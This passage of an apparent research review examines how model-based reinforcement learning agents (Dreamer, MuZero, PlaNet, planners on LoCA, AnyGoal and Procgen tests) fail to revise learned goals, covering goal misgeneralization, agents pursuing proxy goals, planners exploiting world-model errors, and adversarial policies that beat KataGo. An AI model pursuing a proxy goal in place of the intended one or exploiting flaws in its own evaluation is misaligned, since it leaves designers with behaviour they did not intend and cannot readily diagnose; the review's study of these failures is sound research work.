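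Wan and colleagues then mapped the reward that each agent's model predicted for every position of the arm. With the old data in the buffer, the predicted reward at T1 stayed well above 1. A network trained on a mixture of old and new rewards predicts roughly their average. If a third of the examples at T1 still show a reward of 4, the average is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, the same as the reward at T2. With a larger share of old examples, the predicted reward at T1 is higher than at T2. Both agents also did poorly in the third phase, and DreamerV2 was still stuck on the worse target after much longer training.

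With an emptied buffer, the models predicted the new reward at T1 correctly but got the rest of the environment wrong. The robot in the maze could change the entry for the large charger without changing the small charger's, but a neural network has no separate entries. The same weights produce all of its predictions, so training it only on the zone around T1 also changes its predictions at T2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

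An agent that keeps going to T1 after the reward changes learned the intended goal correctly but failed to revise it. Its skilful behaviour may look like goal misgeneralization, but more varied training levels, the natural remedy when an agent has learned a proxy goal, would not address the cause.

Wan and colleagues showed that planning can work, and that the problem lies in how agents learn and store their models. They modified Dyna, which learns values from both real experience and moves simulated with its model. Their version used a linear model with sparse features, so that learning about one state affected only a few others, and it planned from recently visited states. On Mountain Car, it came close to the best possible return after the reward changed, even when up to half the moves were random. The agent struggled again when they replaced the linear model with neural networks. Their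 best neural version kept a large buffer and drew half of its samples from experiences that had earned a reward, but its reward model was still wrong.

### Forgetting only what is out of date

An agent seems to need to keep its old data about T2 and discard its old data about T1. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a buffer that does this. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest experience when it is full, while this one deletes the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood as the new one.

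The agent first moves at random and trains a network to measure distance by placing states close together if a single action separates them and far apart otherwise. It then adds each new experience to a buffer, and if the buffer already holds enough experiences within a fixed distance of the new one, it deletes the oldest of them. In the second phase of LoCA, experiences with a reward of 1 gradually replace those with a reward of 4 around T1, while the experiences around T2 stay in the buffer. The agent doesn't need to detect that a reward has changed, because it replaces old data in the same way whether or not anything is different.

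PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of experience, so they needed an extra step. Their buffer keeps the whole sequence but blanks out the rewards of any state marked as forgotten. From the old sequences, the model can still learn how the arm moves without learning the old reward.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, versus about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the reward at T2. The new buffer also needed much less storage. On Mountain Car it held about 30,000 experiences, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In a small grid world, Dyna with the largest ordinary buffers briefly came close to the best return in the second phase, when new data outnumbered old data near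 T1 and some data about T2 remained. Its return then fell as the data about T2 ran out.

These environments are small, and the targets in the arm task were only about 25 actions away on average. Random movement has to reach most of the important states, or the agent can't learn a useful measure of distance. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect that longer tasks may also require changes to DreamerV2's planning, and that the measure of distance would need updating if the environment's dynamics also changed.

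In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided up the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states by the rewards they give. In LoCA it consistently found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. Each group has its own stored experiences and reward predictor, and all groups share the rest of the world model.

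This agent does have a detector. It trains a classifier on the rewards it has seen so far. When a reward doesn't fit, it works out which group the state belongs to, deletes that group's stored experiences, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's reward predictor. The robot in the maze did much the same when it changed one entry in its table.

In tests with Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer, agents with these partial models adapted faster than agents with local forgetting. The results were similar in two harder versions of LoCA, one with noisy rewards and one that also made the area around T1 slippery in the second phase. Agents with partial models used about as much memory and time as ordinary ones. Grouping states by reward suits LoCA particularly well, though, because only two places give any reward. In a game with dozens of small rewards, the groups might be much harder to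 find.

### Newer agents in a changing world

Most tests of newer agents change how the world works instead of changing a reward, but they still show whether an agent can revise what it has learned. *Mars* (2024) took a DreamerV3 agent trained in the survival game Crafter and put it in seven versions with altered rules. Its reward fell from 11.5 in the ordinary game to between 1.2 and 6.4 in the altered ones. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) found that an agent based on DreamerV3 could keep learning after a change. The agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a change in a real model car's dynamics and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) tested them by changing the speed a simulated runner had to reach. A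 standard Dreamer agent struggled, while versions that conditioned on the current task adapted.

In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) weakened the motors of a simulated walking robot partway through DreamerV3's training. Some agents kept learning from all their stored experience, while others learned only from the newest 10,000 steps. The table gives their average returns after the change.

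| Change | All data | Newest data only |
|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength from then on | 177 | 323 |
| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Half strength alternating with full strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data helped after a large, permanent change but hurt when the old conditions returned or the change was small. With the motors at 60% strength, for example, agents did better if they kept all their data.

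A simple formula explains why the size of the change matters. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity from n₀ old measurements and n₁ new ones, each with noise variance σ², and the true value has shifted by M since the old measurements. The best weight to give the old data is

(σ²/n₁) / (M² + σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁)

With 900 old measurements, 100 new ones and σ² = 1, the weight on the old data is 0.9 if nothing has changed, 0.47 if M is 0.1 and 0.01 if M is 1. Old data helps as long as the error it adds is smaller than the noise it averages out. In LoCA, the old rewards at T1 are wrong by 3 and have no noise, so giving them any weight makes the estimate worse.

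Yang and colleagues also tried to detect changes automatically, from how strongly the robot's joints responded to its actions. In all five runs with a permanent loss of motor strength, the detector located the loss to within an episode. But the rule that decided whether to discard old data chose the better option in only three of the five. Across 24 runs with different kinds of change, the rule was right in 19. Yang and colleagues analyzed the runs after they were complete, so they have yet to show that an agent could make these decisions as it goes.

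TD-MPC2, the planner that searches when it acts, coped much better with the disabled motor. Its return stayed near 800 even with all the old data, compared with 232 for DreamerV3, and discarding old data barely improved it. Search may explain the difference, but the two agents differ in many other ways and the experiment did not isolate its effect.

Even a correct world model may not be enough for an agent that acts without searching. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all of its experience in the buffer. In all three runs, the actor lost the skill for one of the earlier tasks, but the reward model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as before. Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only simulated experience. Dreamer's usual method of training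 the actor failed in all three runs, while having the actor imitate the best of its own simulated attempts worked in all three. No reward changed in this experiment, but it suggests that an agent like Dreamer could correct its reward model and still not act on the correction. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, similarly treat predicting consequences, comparing them and planning how to bring them about as separate abilities that can fail independently.

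An agent may also never come across the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a DreamerV2 agent that had learned a long route around some lava. After the environment changed, its world model still predicted that the lava was harmful. The long route still reached the goal, so the agent kept taking it, collected no evidence against its prediction and never updated its policy. LoCA avoids this problem by starting every episode in the second phase next to the changed reward.

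## How a learned model absorbs the goal it was trained under

The case for planners depends on their knowledge of the world being stored separately from their goal. Anand and colleagues suspected that this separation is incomplete in a learned model, because its training objective and its data both depended on the old tasks. If traces of the old goal remain in the model, a correct new reward model is not enough for competent behaviour.

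### Knowledge that the old goal did not need

MuZero's model has to support only predictions of reward, value and policy. The theory behind this design is value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define using the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a value to each state, the update is

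(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

This is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value that v assigns to the resulting state. A learned model has its own versions of r and p. It is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow.

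*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a version of value equivalence without the set of functions. It requires only that the model assign the true value to each policy in a given set. Planning with the model is guaranteed to find the best policy only if that set contains every deterministic policy. Value equivalence is attractive because a model that skips irrelevant detail needs less memory and computation.

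But what is irrelevant depends on the goal. Suppose the maze entrance has two more doors, one to a storeroom and one to a workshop, both dead ends with no reward. A model that merges these two rooms into a single state still gives every policy its true value, because both rooms are worth 0. If someone then installs a charger in the workshop, no new reward model can reward the workshop without also rewarding the storeroom, because the two rooms share a state. A planner using this model could do no better than guess between the two doors.

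*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research, raises a similar concern that MuZero-style models may omit facts or alternative outcomes that matter for safety but not for the task.

### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

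For MuZero's own policy, the model's predictions were almost exact over short sequences but worsened with length, up to the limit of 10 steps (5 in Breakout). The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied its data. He et al. next tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a longer search will not find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that the policy is worse.

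To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues removed the value function from MuZero's search and estimated the value of each leaf by playing random moves inside the model. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, both with and without guidance from MuZero's learned policy. Unguided search with the learned model did much worse than with the true model in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Search with the learned model did better when guided. It improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than guided search with the true model did, and it never beat the policy in Breakout.

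The policy helps partly by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is accurate. MuZero's selection formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the policy gives one action a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the search has so far found them equally good. After N simulations, all spent on the likely action, the unlikely action's bonus is c × 0.01 × √N, and the likely action's is c × 0.99 × √N / (1 + N). The unlikely action's bonus becomes larger only after 98 simulations. MuZero uses 50 per move in Atari, so the search never tries that action unless random noise is added to the policy.

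He and colleagues describe the result as conservative planning, which is sensible as long as the goal stays the same. If the goal changes, the agent may need actions that its old policy avoided. Guidance from the policy would steer search away from those actions, while unguided search would run into the model's errors. This is an inference, since He and colleagues did not change any rewards. They also caution that their findings may not apply to agents with additional training objectives, such as image reconstruction. In their runs, MuZero played much better with search than with its policy alone, whereas Hamrick and colleagues found little benefit from search at test time in most environments.

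### How a model can learn to ignore the action

A model that predicts the whole next state avoids MuZero's omissions, but it can still absorb a goal from its data. The benchmark *AnyGoal* includes a short proof. Suppose the next state is a fixed function T(z, a) of the current state z and the action a, and all the data come from an expert who always takes the action π(z). Training then checks the model's predictions only for that one action in each state. The predictor

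h(z) = T(z, π(z))

has no error on these data, even though it ignores the action it is given. It has learned what the expert does next, and nothing about what other actions would do. It can't be right in general. If two actions a and a′ lead to different states, h(z) would have to equal both T(z, a) and T(z, a′).

If the robot always took the right-hand door in the maze, a model that predicts room B after any action at the entrance would fit the data perfectly. A planner using this model to find a route to the small charger would calculate that the left-hand door also leads to B.

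Real data usually contain some variety, but a little variety barely penalizes a model for ignoring the action. Suppose the robot went left on 5% of its runs, and a model that ignores the action predicts B with probability 0.95 and A with probability 0.05. We can measure its error in bits, where giving the true outcome half the probability it should have adds one bit. The model's average error is only 0.29 bits on the training data, but 2.2 bits if a planner considers both doors equally often. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that every predictor that ignores the action has an irreducible error on queries like the planner's. Here that error is one bit, the amount of information that the choice of door carries about the next room.

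The multi-step models that failed to adapt in the LoCA tests had a related flaw because their predictions included the old policy's later actions. By contrast, Sobal and colleagues trained their planner on random movement, where the state is a poor predictor of the next action. This may partly explain why the planner adapted so well to new goals.

### New goals made from familiar parts

*AnyGoal* tested how much this matters in practice by training world models on recordings of four standard tasks and then giving them eight new goals in the same environments, with no further training. In TwoRoom, a dot moves through a gap between two rooms. In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In the other two tasks, a simulated robot arm puts a peg into a slot (Insert-Peg) or moves a cube to a target (Cube).

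Statistical checks confirmed that the positions, angles and actions in the new tasks were each within the range of the training data, but their combinations were unusual. In the Push-T recordings, for example, an agent far from the block usually moves towards it, whereas in the new task Avoid-T it must reach a corner without touching the block.

Five of the models learned from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict latent states, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images or compressed versions of them. The other three received the true positions and angles, so errors in interpreting images could not explain their failures. All eight used the same kind of search as PlaNet, looking 25 steps ahead for actions that would bring the predicted state close to a given target. None had a policy, reward model or value function that could carry over the old goal.

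The table shows success rates for four of the image models and one of the true-state predictors, a transformer like the one in LeWorldModel. It omits IRASim because that model did poorly on three of the four training tasks. The last column gives the true-state predictor's error over five environment steps as a multiple of its error on the training task.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state | Error, true state |
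|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** (training) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Follow a set route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 0.05 |
| **Push-T** (training) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 | 1 |
| Avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Lay the block across the mark | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 | 476 |
| Push the block away from the mark | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 | 52 |
| **Insert-Peg** (training) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 | 1 |
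| Move round the box without touching the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 | 1.5 |
| Pull the peg out | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 54 |
| **Cube** (training) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| Move the gripper, not the cube | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 | 14 |
| Grip the cube by its edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 | 940 |

Predictors given the true state could still largely predict free movement after the goal changed. The predictor in the table did at least as well on all four free-movement tasks as on the matching training tasks. On the four tasks that involved moving an object, all three true-state predictors did worse than in training, and in ten of these twelve cases the prediction error was 13 to 1,026 times larger.

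The two exceptions came from a generative predictor that was already much less accurate than the others on the training tasks. Its error grew by a smaller factor but ended up about as large as theirs, so the multiples partly reflect how well each predictor had learned the old task. A larger error doesn't always make a plan fail. When the gripper had to move without the cube, the error rose 14-fold while success rose from 30% to 95%. Many paths lead to a target in open space, and the planner needs only one.

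A model may generalize better in free movement than in contact because an action in open space changes the agent's position by the same amount almost everywhere. The model can learn this effect in one place and reuse it in another. When the agent touches an object, the effect of an action depends on where they meet, the object's orientation and how hard the agent pushes, and the expert's recordings cover only a few of those combinations. *AnyGoal* suggests that a model could still generalize if it learned which few variables matter for each part of the motion, because it would then need data on those variables, not on every combination of variables in the scene.

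Using images adds another source of failure. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and DriftWorld all did badly at avoiding the block, while the true-state predictor succeeded every time. Sensorimotor World Model did much better than LeWorldModel on this task, although the two have nearly the same architecture. One difference is that Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer the action from two consecutive latent states, which forces those states to retain the effects of actions. However, its success rate also fell sharply in tasks that involved moving an object.

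The researchers also tested whether the models ignored actions. They took states from the training data, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal representation changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, such as on the way to the gap in TwoRoom or when approaching the block in Push-T. A weak response does not prove that a prediction is wrong, and the test does not measure how much of the planning failure weak responses explain. But the derivation predicts a weak response from a model that has partly learned the expert's habits.

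The same flaw in a model could cause a capability failure in one agent and persistence with an outdated goal in another. If a model predicts the same future whatever the agent does, a planner has no basis for choosing between actions and may act almost at random. In the maze, it could take either door. An agent like MuZero, whose learned policy guides its search, would be more likely to fall back on its old behaviour.

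### Plans that exploit the model's errors

Search can also make a model's errors more harmful. Suppose a planner compares 300 equally good plans, and the model's errors in rating them are random with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-rated plan will look almost three points better than it is. Planners therefore pick plans partly because the model overrates them, which is known as model exploitation.

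*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in the real environment but the model rates the other higher. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, even if the range contains only policies close to the best. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and cases where all of them have the same value. Unless the model's estimate and the true value increase in the same directions everywhere, some small change of policy will raise the estimate and lower the true value.

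Whenever a faulty model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some other reward function would give the same wrong order in the real environment. So we cannot tell from such a choice alone whether the agent's model or its goal is at fault. However, no faulty model can reproduce certain errors about reward.

Short plans are safer. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the total variation distance between the true and predicted probabilities, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A designer may be willing to ignore reversals of up to ε, meaning cases where the environment favours one policy by at most ε or the model favours the other by at most ε. The paper shows that no larger reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

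H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. A discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, which would require δ to be below about 1 in 110,000. These are worst-case limits, and the reversals in a particular environment may be much smaller.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in recent planners by running each plan in the simulator after every round of search. In one experiment, DINO-WM had to steer a dot through a door in a wall. The predicted distance to the target kept falling as the search continued, but the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the search had solved at some point. This failure rate was at least 14% in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner,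 and at most 8% in the other six.

The model predicted that failed plans would reach the target just as successful ones did, so its predictions were almost useless for detecting failures. In the wall task, the failures came from an error in the training data. The dot moved only half as far in the recorded positions as in the images, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

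Tian and colleagues also found a fix that leaves the model unchanged. They trained a small network to infer the actions that connect two consecutive states, and penalized plans whose actions did not match those inferred from the model's predictions. The network infers only the sum of every five actions, because the models predict one state per five actions and many sequences of five lead to the same state. This check raised success from 39% to 76% in the wall task and from 64% to 79% in a cube-moving task. The benefit is smaller when the agent can replan. In the wall task, a replanning agent succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. The difference is small partly because the standard settings stop each search after 10 rounds.

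Dreamer's actor can exploit errors in the same way, because it learns from simulated experience. A common safeguard is to train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the model is unreliable. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tested this safeguard on Dreamer-style world models in four simulated control tasks, using simulated paths 50 steps long. When a path started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen on familiar paths, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The simulated paths had drifted into states that were common in training, where the predictors agreed.

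The states most familiar to a trained agent are often the ones where it earns a lot of reward. This may explain why the models consistently overestimated the reward along simulated paths. If so, the models tend to simulate success at the old task even when the actions would lead elsewhere. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift is qualitative because it rests on two-dimensional projections of the latent states. They also used simplified versions of the Dreamer models, and the paths were longer than the 16 steps that DreamerV3 simulates.

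### Correcting the model while acting

An agent can correct errors in its model by updating the model after each action to better predict the observed result. But it observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover an error, as happened with the agent that kept taking the long route around the lava.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with a method called OpTTA. It minimizes

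prediction error + α × planning cost

where the planning cost is the average distance to the target that the model predicts for the plans under consideration. Minimizing this cost makes the model more optimistic that those plans will work. Suppose the robot has to reach the small charger, and its model predicts a dead end behind the left-hand door. The planning cost would make the model more inclined to predict that this door leads to the charger. The robot would then try the door, and either reach the charger or collect the data needed to correct the prediction.

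Mete and colleagues tested three latent world models across 15 settings, with changes such as blurred or darkened images, new colours and shapes, and altered mass or damping. In eight settings, they updated only the part of the model that predicts the next state. OpTTA raised the success rate there by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a frozen model, while updates that reduced prediction error alone raised it by 6.9 points. In the other seven settings, they also updated the encoder, and the gains were 13.5 and 7.5 points. Reversing the sign of the planning term, which makes the model pessimistic, gave worse results than leaving the term out.

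Optimism misled the planners in the wall task, but it probably helps here because the agents replanned up to 30 times and carried out only the first part of each plan, so they soon saw evidence against a bad prediction. In TwoRoom with altered images, however, both kinds of update lowered the success rate from 61% to about 57% when they changed only the predictor. Mete and colleagues also changed the world's appearance and physics but not the agent's goal. Their results are encouraging about correcting a model during use, but they do not show that OpTTA would repair a model that had learned to ignore actions.

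### When the model is exact

A planner with a perfect transition model would avoid the prediction errors described so far. Board game programs have such a model because programmers can give them the rules. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, always calculates correctly which position a move will produce. But its search usually has to stop long before the end of the game, so it relies on a learned value function to judge the position it has reached.

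*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo. They won by exploiting its blind spots, without playing strong Go. Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

A search that uses exact rules can still make this kind of mistake. Suppose a group of KataGo's stones is certain to be captured in 40 moves, and the search looks 20 moves ahead. If the value function rates the group as safe in every position within those 20 moves, examining more of them will not reveal the danger. The search has to reach the capture, or at least positions that the value function evaluates correctly. Hamrick and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave MuZero a perfect simulator but removed its policy's guidance.

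KataGo's losses are capability failures, because its search was still optimizing for a win. But a program that overrates certain positions will steer towards them much as a program that preferred them would, so a few lost games might not be enough to tell whether a program's evaluations or its goal is at fault.

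## Tests in which a proxy goal comes apart from the intended goal

A test can show which goal an agent has learned if the intended goal and the likely proxy lead to different places. The best-known example is the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses to explain goal misgeneralization. The reinforcement-learning agents tested this way all appear to be model-free, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about planners.

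### A moved coin and three mazes

Langosco and colleagues built four tests by modifying Procgen games. For each, they trained an agent with PPO, then put it in altered levels without further training.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end | The coin is in a random place | Generally ran past the coin to the right end |
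| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with two objects | A yellow line earns the reward | The maze holds a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

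Neither object in the two-object maze is a yellow line, so neither is the correct choice. The test shows that this agent relied on colour more than shape, which is a failure only if the designer wanted it to seek lines.

In the game with keys and chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was useful. In the test, half of the keys were useless, and fetching them only delayed the reward. The agent sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown on screen as its inventory, and spent the rest of the episode doing so, leaving chests unopened.

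An agent that pursues a proxy goal can still often reach the intended one. In another CoinRun experiment (*CoinRun*, 2023), the standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent kept running to the right after passing the coin. Many coins lie on the agent's way. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

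Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with V-MPO, another model-free method, over ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed.

Both groups could prevent the failure by varying the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. The agent in the cheese maze needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

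### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues tested in CoinRun whether the policy and value function (the critic) that PPO trains together represent the same goal. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then replaced the solid wall at the end with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

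These two proxies coincided throughout training because the wall always stopped the agent. The result means a correct critic would not guarantee a correct actor. It also makes "the agent's goal" harder to define for any design that stores its goal in several places, as Dreamer and MuZero do.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a PPO agent in CoinRun that could ask an expert for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask for help requested it only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

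### Measuring whether a path looks goal-directed

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a path, an "agent" pursuing a goal and a "device" with fixed responses. They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid where the possible goals were the individual squares. The probability of a path under each explanation is

p_agent(path) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

p_device(path) = Σ P(path | device) × P(device)

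Suppose a path has 12 moves, and each is the only best move towards a particular square. An agent that heads for that square but chooses randomly among the four directions a fraction ε of the time makes each of these moves with probability 1 − 3ε/4. Averaging (1 − 3ε/4)¹² over ε from 0 to 1 gives about 0.10. If there are 400 equally likely goals, this goal alone contributes about 1 in 3,900 to the path's probability. An agent moving at random would produce the same path with a probability of about 1 in 17 million. A single goal can therefore explain a long path well, even when the measure spreads probability over hundreds of goals.

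The devices made a fixed move for each type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The table below gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation. The last column is the probability that the path came from an agent.

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
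| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure separates the capability failure from the other three behaviours. It does not separate the misgeneralizing agent from the successful one and isn't meant to, because the misgeneralizing agent can be identified by its low test reward.

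The test was easy, though, because Langosco and colleagues scripted all four behaviours instead of taking them from trained agents, and their devices had no information about their position on the grid. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible range of candidate goals. A policy that stores the right move for every square would also produce the same paths as a planner, so a high score does not show which mechanism produced the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

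### Shields, apples and trees

Learned goals can also fall between the intended goal and the proxy. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, a V-MPO agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1 and a monster attack gives −1. If the agent has a shield, the attack destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent should therefore collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once there are none.

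Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes can do well by always preferring shields. After the monsters had gone, this agent collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps, though it still collected some apples. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved nearly the same as the one trained on 200.

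The reward data in Monster Gridworld are clear, unlike those in CoinRun, and this difference matters for planners. Every reward in CoinRun comes when the agent is at both the coin and the end of the level, so the data don't show which one is rewarded. In Monster Gridworld, apples gave reward in training and shields never did. The agent learned to prefer shields because they helped it get reward, and it never saw in its short episodes when they stopped being useful.

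In Tree Gridworld, another example from the same paper, the agent causes the distribution shift itself. It earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.22 with five trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

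Shah and colleagues describe the tree-chopping agent as pursuing the wrong goal, chopping as fast as possible instead of sustainably. However, an agent that values trees correctly but does not know how they grow back would do the same. A planner might avoid the mistake if its model included regrowth and it looked far enough ahead, but the model would have to learn about empty forests before the agent had seen one.

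### Atari games made easier

Researchers can also simplify a game and see whether a trained agent can still play it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent normally moves its paddle with the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's position from the paddle. In the "lazy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

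The table gives average scores for PPO agents and for small groups of people. People learned on the original game only.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
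| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this to about 30 variations of 17 games, most of them simplifications. They tested agents trained with DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA, and several agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Every type of agent performed worse overall on the altered games. IMPALA still averaged above the human expert level, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games used to compare agents with people. An agent that uses decision trees over objects had the smallest overall drop, about 20%.

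About 130 people played the same 15 games, each learning one game for 10 to 15 minutes. Their scores rose on 13 of the altered versions and fell on two. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Blüml and colleagues chose games that most agents had done badly on and that they expected people to cope with. Still, the results are strong evidence that the changes did not make the games harder.

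The score drops are weaker evidence about goals. The Pong agent had learned the wrong cue for the ball's position, and one could describe it either as competently following the opponent's paddle or as incompetently trying to return the ball. In Kangaroo, the agent had learned to earn points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys took away its usual source of reward. The PPO agent trained on the altered version also scored 0, which suggests that it never learned to climb to the baby kangaroo. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that would be a capability failure. Most of the drops could come from a wrong goal, a misleading cue or a missing skill, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

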